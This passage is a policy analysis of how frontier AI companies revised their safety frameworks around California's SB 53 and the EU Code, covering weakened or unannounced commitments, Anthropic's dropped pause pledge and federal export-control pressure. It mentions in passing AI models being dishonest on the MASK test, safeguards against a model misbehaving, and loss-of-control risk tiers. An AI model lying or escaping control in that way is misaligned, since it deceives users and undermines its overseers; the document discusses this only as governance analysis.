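The five American companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines neared. The institute found that the frameworks still rarely contained numerical thresholds and that independent oversight remained weak. OpenAI's leadership could still overrule its safety advisory group, and the experts could not tell who at Google DeepMind had the authority to stop a release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous.

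Among the five companies with frameworks, the framework grade is one step higher than the risk assessment grade at Anthropic, Meta and xAI, the same at OpenAI and one step lower at Google DeepMind. The gap is small, whereas it should be large if the threat of laws had led companies to improve their documents but not their testing. However, different graders may have scored the two areas.

The testing also had serious gaps. None of the companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the institute selected. Such a trial measures how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task. Almost none had an independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that it had been using its model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it. OpenAI could have withheld this unflattering fact, and the other companies disclosed nothing comparable.

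The institute gave its experts a summary of the relevant parts of the EU Code and of state laws in California, New York and Illinois. It told them not to use the summary as a marking scheme, but a framework with a section for each legal requirement may still have looked better to someone who had just read the list. The grades are therefore not fully independent of the laws whose effect they might help to measure. They also show little overall improvement. Of the eight companies the institute had graded the previous winter, only Meta received a higher grade.

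### Mistral, Meta and the Chinese developers

Mistral's record suggests that proximity to a strict regulator is not enough to produce good public disclosure. The company is based in France, signed the EU Code and had promised a framework in Seoul, but it had not published one by June 2026 and came last of the nine companies. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset that matches legal rules with real cases, describes Mistral's model cards from 2023 and 2024 as mostly benchmark scores, with few details about safety testing.

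Mistral may have written a framework that the public cannot see, because signatories of the Code send theirs to the EU's AI Office. The office was not due to gain the power to impose fines until August 2, 2026, two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence. Mistral's low score is therefore evidence of how a company acted under an EU duty that could not yet be enforced with fines. The score would be more damning if Mistral had still published nothing a year later.

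Meta refused to sign the EU Code in July 2025, but in April 2026 it published a much longer framework and rose from sixth place to fourth. Zhu counts 57 new commitments in that version, more than twice as many as in any other revision. California's SB 53 had been in force for three months by then. It is a better explanation for the change than the EU Code, because Meta had declined to follow the Code but risked penalties under SB 53.

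Meta's new framework was more detailed but less strict in one important respect. Under the old framework, Meta would not release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold until it had reduced the risk. Meta's own list of changes records a switch from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". In practice the change is smaller than it sounds, because the new version requires strong evidence that the safeguards work. The experts praised Meta's description of how attackers might misuse its models, but complained that Meta had not disclosed some thresholds and that its board had no power over releases.

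Chinese companies are an imperfect comparison group, even though American state laws put less pressure on most of them. None of the three in the index had published a framework, while all five American companies had. But Chinese companies face binding rules and official standards at home, and their government relies less on companies describing their own policies in public, so a missing framework does not prove that a Chinese developer manages risks less carefully. The institute gave its experts a guide to Chinese law because of these differences.

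Of the three, only Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, answered the institute's survey. Alibaba Cloud earned credit for openly reporting its model's tendency to misbehave. It is hard to attribute either disclosure to the threat of an American or European mandate. Z.ai had also signed the Seoul commitments and, like Mistral, had not published the framework it promised. The summit deadline mainly influenced companies in the United States, which had more capable models and received more press attention.

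### Fuller documents or documents of the expected shape

The argument that approaching laws made AI companies' documents more complete is based mainly on what the companies added. Zhu traced 12 revisions, six from before January 1, 2026 and six from after.

| Revisions | Commitments weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six before SB 53 took effect | 113 | 32 | 52 |
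| Six after | 117 | 45 | 121 |

Companies added more than twice as many commitments in the later revisions as in the earlier ones. Meta accounts for nearly half of the 121 additions. Naver's count of nine is probably too high, because its earlier framework is available in English only as a summary. Without those two companies, the average is still about 14 additions per revision after the law took effect, compared with 9 before. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision is the best example of real improvement. It added 11 commitments, strengthened 10 and weakened 6, and it now covers risks from models that the company uses only internally.

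But weakened and removed commitments still made up most of the changes to existing text, at 78% before the law took effect and 72% after. These shares are somewhat too high, because Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one way and weaker in another. Zhu also gave every change equal weight, although a promise not to release a dangerous model matters more than a promise to hold a meeting.

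Microsoft's revision of February 2026 supports the less flattering reading, that companies wrote what the laws led people to expect and little more. The company had voluntarily promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. It changed this to at least every twelve months, the longest interval that the EU Code allows between reviews, and explained in its list of changes that it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". The commitment is small, but no other weakening in the record is linked so directly to a law.

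xAI's revision of June 2026 is more serious. Its previous framework had set a number. The company would deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The new version replaced this with a general statement that xAI applies "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with a margin of security. Systemic risk is the EU Code's term. The Code also requires measurable risk tiers, so xAI had adopted the Code's vocabulary while dropping one of its own measurements. The old threshold was admittedly a poor one, since a model could pass it while lying 49% of the time.

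Companies also disclosed improvements more fully than cutbacks. Zhu found that companies' own accounts of their revisions did not fully disclose 70% of the weakened or removed commitments and 52% of the strengthened ones. A company that wanted to impress legislators would behave this way, but so would one whose staff enjoyed describing their new work. The difference almost disappeared when Zhu gave companies credit for partly mentioning a change.

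The resemblance between frameworks and laws is weaker evidence than it looks, because legislators had copied from the companies. According to the findings in SB 53, which OmniCompliance-100K reproduces, major developers had "already voluntarily established" frontier AI frameworks as good practice. The legislators wanted a mandate because not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail. A framework that covers thresholds and safeguards may therefore resemble the statute only because legislators based the statute on existing frameworks.

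The most useful observations are those that this copying cannot explain. Anthropic's new tiers for manipulation, which broadened disclosure, and Microsoft's longer review interval, which weakened a commitment, both follow legal texts and depart from what the companies had written before. Laws seem to have moved companies towards the legal standard, whether they had fallen short of it or gone beyond it.

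The main rival explanation for the fuller text is that models became more capable. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. This could account for longer sections on biological risk and for some of Meta's additions. It does not explain why xAI renamed its framework two days before a statute took effect, or why Microsoft needed to review its framework only half as often even though the technology was advancing faster.

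## How legal force changes what companies write

Microsoft narrowed one of its promises to what the law required. Companies have another reason to promise less once a government can fine them for breaking their published commitments.

In the invented examples from earlier, company B promises to halt development within 48 hours of a bad test result and publish the result within 30 days, and company A says it "may pause development as appropriate". As long as both promises are voluntary, B's looks better, and B risks only embarrassment if it misses a deadline. If a law makes companies follow their frameworks, B breaks that law by halting after 60 hours or publishing on day 35, even by accident. A can hardly break it because its wording is so vague, so B's lawyers will want the same wording.

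B could also delete its promise or move it to a document that the law doesn't cover. It would do best to act before the law applies, because afterwards it may have to justify the change in public. Companies that reason this way are likely to weaken their frameworks in the months before a law takes effect. xAI's last revision before SB 53 took effect instead mostly added or strengthened commitments, but a single revision is weak evidence.

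Companies' incentive to write vague promises depends on the penalty for breaking them. Suppose a company makes ten dated promises for each model, releases four models a year and misses one deadline in 20. It would commit two violations a year, which under SB 53 could bring at most $2 million in fines. Every company that must publish a framework has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fines would be less than 0.4% of its revenue. A public lawsuit could hurt the company more than the fines. Late amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to a California State Assembly analysis. This also weakened the incentive to be vague.

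### What SB 53 requires

The main duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The table is based on the statute's text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces.

| Duty | What the law settles | What the company decides |
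|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, security and internal use of models | How strict each policy is |
| Follow the framework | Fines for failing to comply | What there is to comply with |
| Explain material changes | Publication of the new text and a justification within 30 days | Which changes to treat as material, a term the law leaves undefined |
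| Publish a transparency report by the day a new model is released | Summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement | How detailed the summaries are |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | An exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith | What to say beyond the required topics |

A company can therefore comply by covering all ten topics with commitments vague enough to be hard to break. If companies do this, the law should increase the range of topics they cover more than the specificity of what they disclose.

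The good-faith exemption makes the problem worse because it covers statements but not conduct. A developer may escape a fine for honestly but wrongly reporting that its model is safe, but missing its own 48-hour deadline violates its framework even if it acted in good faith. The size of the fine depends on how serious the violation was.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for these fines. That protects companies from numerous private lawsuits, but the attorney general cannot see whether a company halted development on time. SB 53 helps by protecting employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a violation. Precise promises are more useful to these employees because they can point to a date or a test score.

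The law also keeps some information from the public. Every three months, large developers must normally send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Late amendments removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* adds that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what information about such models a developer should disclose.

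### What the EU Code asks for

The EU Code of Practice leaves companies less freedom over what they write. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) summarises several of its measures. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must develop scenarios for how each risk could cause harm. Their testing should include an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour, an area where most frameworks previously scored close to zero.

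A signatory also commits to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a company might write to meet these demands. One of its thresholds for cyberattacks is reached when a model can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The draft shows that a document written for a regulator can contain a measurable threshold, though METR warns that the draft may not fully comply with the Code and that its safeguards may be too weak.

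According to Zhu, signatories must assess their framework at least once a year, explain in a changelog how and why they changed it, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The public may see less than the regulator does. OpenAI, for instance, describes its published document as a summary of the framework it maintains under the Code. If the full version has numbers that the summary lacks, the law may have made OpenAI's commitments more precise without improving its public disclosure.

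### One company, two documents

As SB 53 approached, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 rather than adapting its well-known Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to the law. The company explained that the new framework would serve for SB 53 and other regulation, while the RSP would remain its voluntary policy and set out what it believed best practice should be.

OpenAI made a similar split five months later. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a *Frontier Governance Framework* focused on specific legal obligations. In that document, the company writes that it designed the framework to meet "baseline legal requirements". OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

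Companies have ordinary reasons to keep their main safety policy separate from their legal compliance documents. California and the EU define serious risk differently, and a company may not want to rewrite its policy whenever a legislature changes a definition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves statutory definitions to other documents, so that the policy can focus on the dangers the company considers most serious.

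A compliance document can also cover more risks than a voluntary one. On its page about voluntary commitments, Anthropic lists cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear weapons, and harmful manipulation among the risks its compliance framework covers. The thresholds in its voluntary RSP cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. Readers can now learn more about how Anthropic handles cyber risk from the compliance framework than from the RSP's thresholds.

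But the split also lets a company choose which of its promises a court can enforce. SB 53 punishes a developer for failing to follow "its own frontier AI framework". If that means only the document the company has labelled as its framework, the company can make ambitious promises in its voluntary policy without risking a penalty under SB 53. Company B could keep its 48-hour rule in the voluntary policy and put "may pause as appropriate" in the compliance document.

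It is uncertain whether this would work. The statute defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, which could describe the RSP or the Preparedness Framework too. OpenAI's two documents are especially hard to separate because OpenAI says that together they describe its practices, and the new one refers readers to an appendix of the old one. The ban on misleading statements also applies outside the compliance document. A company could violate it by advertising a voluntary rule it had already decided to ignore, but probably not by later changing its mind about a rule it had meant to keep.

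### The same subject in two wordings

Zhu's comparison of Anthropic's documents includes a pair of clauses on checking security. The first appeared in version 2.2 of the RSP, from May 2025, and Anthropic dropped it from the RSP in February 2026. Zhu treats a passage in the second version of the compliance framework as its surviving counterpart.

| Question | RSP 2.2 | Frontier Compliance Framework |
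|---|---|---|
| How firm is the commitment? | Anthropic will develop plans, which it "expects" to include certain checks | Anthropic states that it already tests its controls regularly and has them independently reviewed |
| What do the checks involve? | Auditing a sample of controls to see whether they work, and independently validating the threat models and risk assessments | Penetration tests, "third party risk assessments", vulnerability disclosure programmes and practice exercises |
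| Who does the testing? | Expert attackers who are "industry-renowned" and have won recognition in competitions | No qualifications given |
| Who sees the findings? | Management, on an "appropriate cadence" | Nobody named |

The older clause is more specific about methods and people. An outsider could look up whether the testers had won recognition in competitions. The newer phrase, "third party risk assessments", is less clear because it could mean that outsiders assess Anthropic or that Anthropic assesses its suppliers.

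The newer clause is firmer in one way, however, because it describes tests as current practice, whereas Anthropic had previously promised only to make plans. If Anthropic stopped testing altogether, its statement would be false. The move to a legal document therefore produced a claim that is easier to enforce but describes much less. Zhu selected this clause from many to illustrate a change that Anthropic had not announced, so it may not be typical.

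OpenAI's compliance document has a similar mixture. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", so it could consult no one without breaching that statement. It calls its cyber thresholds measurable, but in the public text it describes the middle tier as "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" and gives no test score. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and sets no tiers for it.

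The Preparedness Framework sets a numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The new document's top tier for loss of control is a related threshold, but it is defined as a model that is better than the most expert humans at most complex projects. An outsider could argue for years about whether a model had reached that tier.

OpenAI is much more exact about procedure. It will publish a changelog within 30 days of a material update, assess the framework at least every 12 months, and decide every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. These periods closely follow SB 53 and the Code. OpenAI set deadlines where the law already required them and mostly kept its discretion elsewhere.

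OpenAI does make one substantive promise in firm language. If the risk remaining after safeguards is above an acceptable level, it will not deploy the model without further safeguards, but OpenAI decides what level is acceptable. Legal force can't fully explain such subjective wording, since *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found the same terms in documents that companies wrote before SB 53 applied.

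### An alleged violation

A dispute in February 2026 showed how ambiguity can protect a company. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks edits to AI companies' policies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at cyberattacks. The group said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

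*Fortune* reported that OpenAI disputed this and said it was complying with the law. The company considered the framework's wording ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and it did not believe this model could.

The allegation does not establish a violation. But the argument was about the meaning of a sentence OpenAI had written. OpenAI would have had no such defence if it had said plainly that the safeguards applied to every model with high cyber capability, and the Midas Project would have had no case if OpenAI had said plainly that they did not. Vague wording is safe only if an enforcer accepts the company's reading, so a careful lawyer might prefer a precise but narrow promise.

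### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause on its own if it had to. Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, removed that commitment.

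Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will maintain its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. It moved stronger measures, such as protecting its models from theft by the most capable governments, to a list of industry-wide recommendations and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

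Anthropic would still delay a model if the company had a clear lead in developing an extremely capable one and could not yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It would also delay a model if all its relevant competitors could make such an argument for their own models and Anthropic had not matched their safeguards. Both conditions depend on Anthropic's judgement of what other companies are doing.

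Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, gives a further reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He writes that under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause, possibly for years, if it had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He says staff therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models fell short of the threshold or that safeguards were on track. Karnofsky does not think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

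A legal penalty could create the same pressure. Suppose company B keeps its exact rule about 15 tasks out of 50, and a model completes 16. B can halt development, or it can decide that one task was badly designed and should not count. A precise rule is harder to reinterpret, so B would be tempted to adjust the measurement instead. A regulator who reads only the framework would not notice that adjustment.

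Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They say that breaking the old promise would have brought public scrutiny, and that pausing would have shown that Anthropic considered the danger serious. Acknowledging high risk in a report that also justifies deployment would have less effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

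Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote already let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, but it now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do or if it has a clear lead.

In return, Anthropic added a public list of safety goals, which it does not treat as binding, and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including internal models that pose significant extra risk. Williams and Freund became more positive about the revision after studying these additions, though they note that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticised the company for basically giving up on hard commitments, but thought it better to break them officially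 now than silently later.

There is little evidence that SB 53 caused the change. Karnofsky had been pushing for it for about a year, starting well before California's governor signed the law. Anthropic had also already published a separate compliance document, which probably reduced the RSP's exposure to enforcement. The ban on misleading statements might have made the company less comfortable with a promise it doubted it would keep, but this motive doesn't appear in Anthropic's policy or in Karnofsky's explanation of the decision.

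In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced them, publish the findings and answer to an agency with power to act. A company that only wanted to escape enforceable duties would be unlikely to propose them. The proposal fits the collective action argument better, because a law would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

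### Changes that companies do not announce

Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote that the law would prevent developers from quietly abandoning their commitments. Anthropic dropped its own pause commitment openly, but the same revision also contained many smaller changes. Zhu's study measures how many of them a reader could learn about from Anthropic's explanation.

Working from 43 published versions, Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who was responsible, how firmly the company was bound, what it would disclose or what would follow from a result. Zhu then compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, and put it in one of three groups:

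- **Announced:** the account shows that this commitment changed and in which direction.
- **Partially announced:** the account names the commitment or its general topic, but not what happened to it.
- **Silent:** the account does not mention the change at all.

Companies published an account for eight of the 12 revisions, which contained 392 material changes. Of these changes, 118 (30%) were silent and 134 were partially announced. If partial announcements also count as failures, the failure rate is 64%.

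| Revision | Material changes | Silent | Silent or partially announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 42 | 24% | 57% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 21 | 62% | 86% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 86 | 31% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 27 | 11% | 48% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 81 | 42% | 67% |

Anthropic's account of its February revision ran to more than 14,000 words and explained the pause decision thoroughly, but it did not mention that Anthropic had also dropped a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also did not connect the missing security audits with the compliance document. Anthropic had said much less about its first retreat on pausing, in October 2024, and its account of that revision did not identify the retreat.

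SB 53's duty to justify changes has not obviously made them easier to follow. The share of changes that were unannounced or only partially announced was 60% in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made things worse, and some of the later ones were to voluntary documents that the duty may not cover. Because companies must give a reason for their changes but don't have to list them, a company can explain in one paragraph why it made its safeguards "more flexible" without saying which ones it weakened.

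xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The latest, from June 2026, contained 44 material changes and came five months after SB 53 took effect. This would be a breach if the law covered xAI, if the changes were material in the legal sense, and if xAI had not published a justification that Zhu missed.

Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy showing all additions and deletions would meet most of this requirement. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven RSP revisions, though not for the largest. Zhu tested the method on a small revision with five material changes. The marked-up copy showed all five, while Anthropic's written summaries did not fully announce two of them. Readers also need the old text to check the changelog, but Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance framework from its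 website.

The percentages depend on some close judgement calls. Zhu was the only human coder and used Claude models for the first round of coding and for the checks. The models agreed well on whether a commitment had changed, but less well on whether a company had announced the change. Counting whole sections instead of single commitments also lowered the silent share from 30% to 20% and the combined share from 64% to 49%.

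### Evidence from financial reporting

Financial regulators have much more experience with enforceable disclosure, and fear of lawsuits has not always made companies vague. A 1995 American law protects companies from liability for incorrect forecasts if they gave investors meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Nelson and Pritchard (2016), in *Carrot or Stick?*, studied these warnings before and after 2005, when the SEC began requiring companies to include risk factors in their annual reports.

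While the warnings were voluntary, companies at greater risk of being sued listed more risks, updated them more and described them more readably than other companies. After the mandate, the lower-risk companies improved and the difference narrowed. But the high-risk companies' warnings gave investors significantly more information about the companies' actual risks only while the warnings were voluntary.

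A specific warning protects a company from investors' lawsuits, but a specific promise under SB 53 gives the attorney general something to enforce. This may explain why legal risk encouraged detail in financial disclosures but could discourage it in AI safety disclosures. An AI law could offer similar protection to developers that promptly disclose a bad test result. SB 53's good-faith exemption offers limited protection of this kind, but it does not help a company that breaks a precise commitment.

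Closer supervision can also reduce what companies volunteer. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 put large American banks under stricter oversight. *The Impact of Banking Regulation on Voluntary Disclosures* (Kleymenova and Zhang, 2019) found that these banks then issued fewer forecasts. Like a safety commitment, a forecast is a definite statement about the future that a company may later have to explain. But the act changed banks' business in many other ways, and they may also have issued fewer forecasts because their profits became harder to predict.

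A mandate may also reduce disclosure by companies it does not cover. Breuer, Hombach and Müller (2022), in *When You Talk, I Remain Silent*, found that unregulated companies disclosed less when regulated companies in their industry had to disclose. Investors could learn about the industry from the mandatory reports, so unregulated companies had less need to publish their own. This effect is probably weaker for AI safety, because one developer's test results reveal little about another developer's model. A small developer might still stop publishing a safety framework if customers came to think only large companies need one.

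### Whether a lower promise can be worth more

A weaker commitment can reduce risk more than an ambitious one if it is enforceable. Suppose an ambitious safeguard would reduce risk by 10 units and a modest one by 4. If a company would keep an enforceable promise of the modest safeguard 90% of the time, that promise would reduce risk by 3.6 units on average. A voluntary promise of the ambitious safeguard would reduce risk more only if the company kept it more than 36% of the time.

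Wang and colleagues found evidence that companies had kept about half of their White House pledges, which would favour the ambitious promise. But most of those pledges demanded far less sacrifice than stopping work on a leading model. Karnofsky does not believe that any frontier company would pause for a significant time because of a voluntary policy, and Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would. If they are right, the pause commitment was a poor prediction of what Anthropic would do.

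The old RSP may still have been useful in other ways. Karnofsky credits it with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak for certain dangerous uses, because many teams worked towards a goal the company had announced. An ambitious promise can therefore improve safety even if the company would abandon it in an emergency. But Karnofsky also argues that goals motivate people best when they are achievable, and that the higher levels of the old policy were not.

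The case for lower promises also depends on the promise being clear enough to enforce. If a developer reduced its commitment from pausing all development to publishing a risk report every six months, the attorney general could check whether the report appeared. If the developer instead wrote that it "may publish reports where appropriate", the law would add nothing, because no conduct would break the promise. Anthropic's schedule of a risk report every three to six months is clear enough to enforce, but Anthropic put it in the RSP, which it calls voluntary.

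## When a threat is credible and a disclosure can be checked

A clearly worded promise does little good if nobody can tell whether the company kept it, or if nobody would act on a breach. Similarly, a threat of regulation works only if companies believe the government will act and somebody can check what they publish in response.

### What makes a threat credible

*Legislative Threats* (Halfteck, 2006) analyses how legislators change companies' behaviour without passing a law. The legislators supply the incentive, and the companies write their own rules. Bargaining over those rules can produce better ones than the legislators first had in mind, but it also gives companies more power over their own regulation. Halfteck calls the result "islands of self-regulation".

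A company is more likely to take a threat seriously if it knows who can act, when they will act and what would satisfy them. The Federal Trade Commission's 1998 warning gave websites until the end of that year to adopt the four privacy practices. But the commission could only ask Congress for a general privacy law, and Congress never passed one. In the earlier model, a threat is credible whenever the law is worth more than it costs, but in practice the law also needs enough votes to pass.

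Héritier and Eckert studied voluntary agreements in the European plastics and paper industries. They found that the threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate themselves, but once the companies had averted the law, they were under much less pressure to carry out their agreements. Market incentives then explained why the paper industry did better than the plastics industry. Paper mills, for example, can use waste paper as a raw material, so they have a commercial reason to keep collecting it, while old PVC is harder to recycle at a profit.

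Publishing bad test results is more like recycling PVC. A few large customers may want the information, but a developer seldom gains by telling everyone that its safeguards failed. So if a threat prompts good AI disclosure and then fades, the disclosure will probably get worse.

Even a credible threat can fail from the start. Meyer examined self-regulation in intermodal transport, which moves freight containers between ships, trains and trucks. Companies believed the European Commission would legislate, and European institutions had considerable control over the private negotiations, yet the threat did not have the intended effect, possibly because companies wanted different rules. A threat gives all of them a reason to agree on something, but some may prefer the law to the agreement their rivals want. AI developers could divide in the same way over a common testing standard, since a demanding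 one would suit those that already have large testing teams.

### Federal AI policy as a threat

American AI developers have faced possible new state requirements and, at the same time, possible federal action to remove those requirements. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1. On December 11 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

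That order could not repeal SB 53, and companies did not treat it as a reason to wait. Anthropic published its compliance framework eight days later, and xAI published its revision on December 30. A company takes a large risk if it bets on a court blocking a law that takes effect in three weeks. The prospect of an override might matter more a year before the law takes effect, when a company can still save money by delaying its preparations.

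Companies also try to influence what an override would contain. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked bill that Anthropic drafted and shared with Congress. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Mowshowitz was not convinced that passing it would be better than passing nothing.

In June 2026 the president signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* highlights Section 3(c), under which nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing anyway without an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

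Formally, a developer could refuse to take part. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Two weeks after the ban, OpenAI confirmed that it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to RANE (2026). OpenAI said it did not want this to become the long-term default.

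FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement involuntary licensing in practice, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare, calls it a de facto licensing system. The order gave the government no new power to punish a developer that refused, but the threat was credible because the government had another power and had just used it.

Developers and the public knew much less about what the government wanted. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites reports that the administration finalised the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Conner notes that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether a developer could still share a model with other governments. In November, The Information reported that the administration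 was refusing to release information about the framework.

The table compares these federal threats with SB 53 in the three months before it took effect.

| Threat | Who could act | When | What would satisfy them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, late 2025 | California's attorney general | From January 1, 2026 | A public framework and public reports on new models |
| FRONTIER Act | Nobody, unless Congress passes it | Frameworks due a year after enactment | Public frameworks and risk assessments |
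| Framework under the June order | The administration, indirectly | Before a model's release | Private access, on unpublished terms |
| Export controls | The Commerce Department | At any time | No clear public rule |

Only SB 53 combined an authority able to act, a date, and a published standard for public disclosure. It also prompted the clearest changes in companies' documents, such as xAI's new title. The administration showed in June that it could act within days, but this gave developers no guidance on what to publish.

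Axios' *AI+ Government* calls these case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy". They have another weakness as a threat, which works only if companies expect that complying will keep them out of trouble. Transformer's commentary on the episode, *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, suggests that the administration may have been continuing a feud with Anthropic over military uses of its models. If other developers believe this, they may put more effort into staying on good terms with officials than into writing better safety reports.

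The interventions may even discourage candour. FAI attributes the action against Anthropic to security fears, so a developer that publishes alarming results about its model's hacking abilities might now worry that officials will restrict the model, whereas a vaguer report would attract less attention.

### Private access and public disclosure

A developer that lets officials test its AI model in private can satisfy the government without telling anyone else what they found. This differs from the models of companies deterring a law, where the regulator judges the same reports that the public reads, so a company has to inform the public to persuade the regulator.

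Suppose a developer's safeguards fail one round of tests. If the developer tells officials privately, they can ask for a fix before release. Publishing the failure would also reveal it to attackers, competitors and journalists. Once officials know, publishing does nothing more to reassure them, so the developer has less reason to publish than it had before the government asked for access.

Private access could also have the opposite effect. A developer that has already run the tests and written up the results for officials can produce a public version with little extra work. Publishing a claim that officials know to be false would also be risky. NYU Stern notes that the June order lays the groundwork for a government benchmark to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. If the government published such a benchmark, developers could report their scores and readers could compare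 them.

These benefits depend on the government being open about its side of the arrangement. *Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) studies how governments use threats of regulation against internet companies and recommends making routine communications between regulators and companies more transparent. This would reduce the risk of abuse while keeping regulation effective. For AI, the administration could publish the framework and a list of the models it has examined, but keep the details of dangerous tests secret.

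Federal pressure has so far visibly affected who could use a model and when. These effects are not evidence that developers published better safety information.

### Responsible Care and self-policing

Companies in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had to commit publicly to codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and responding to emergencies. They assessed their own progress, and in the programme's early years their association did not require outside inspections or expel members that fell short.

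Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic releases that factories had to report from 1987 to 1996, weighted by how harmful each chemical is. Members did not improve faster than the others, and some results suggested they improved more slowly. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later studied 1988 to 2001 and estimated that taking part raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants.

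The threat of regulation helped get chemical companies to sign up, but these studies suggest that it did not make them cleaner than their competitors. The association did not punish members that performed badly. Secrecy was not the main problem, because anyone could look up a member's toxic releases.

For AI developers, the chance that outsiders will discover a broken promise is probably much lower. Suppose a developer would save $2 million by cutting short tests it had promised to finish, but would lose $20 million in business if the public found out. Breaking the promise pays if the chance of exposure is below 10%. A rule that raised that chance from 5% to 15% would change the developer's decision, even if the potential loss stayed the same.

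Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined when companies keep such promises in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had committed to policing themselves under an EPA policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel looked at whether the plants that made this commitment improved their compliance practices and results.

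Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators kept a close watch on them and their competitors. Regulators tend to watch plants that have problems, which should have made close surveillance look less effective than it was. Plants with a poor compliance record, which most needed self-policing, were less likely to follow through.

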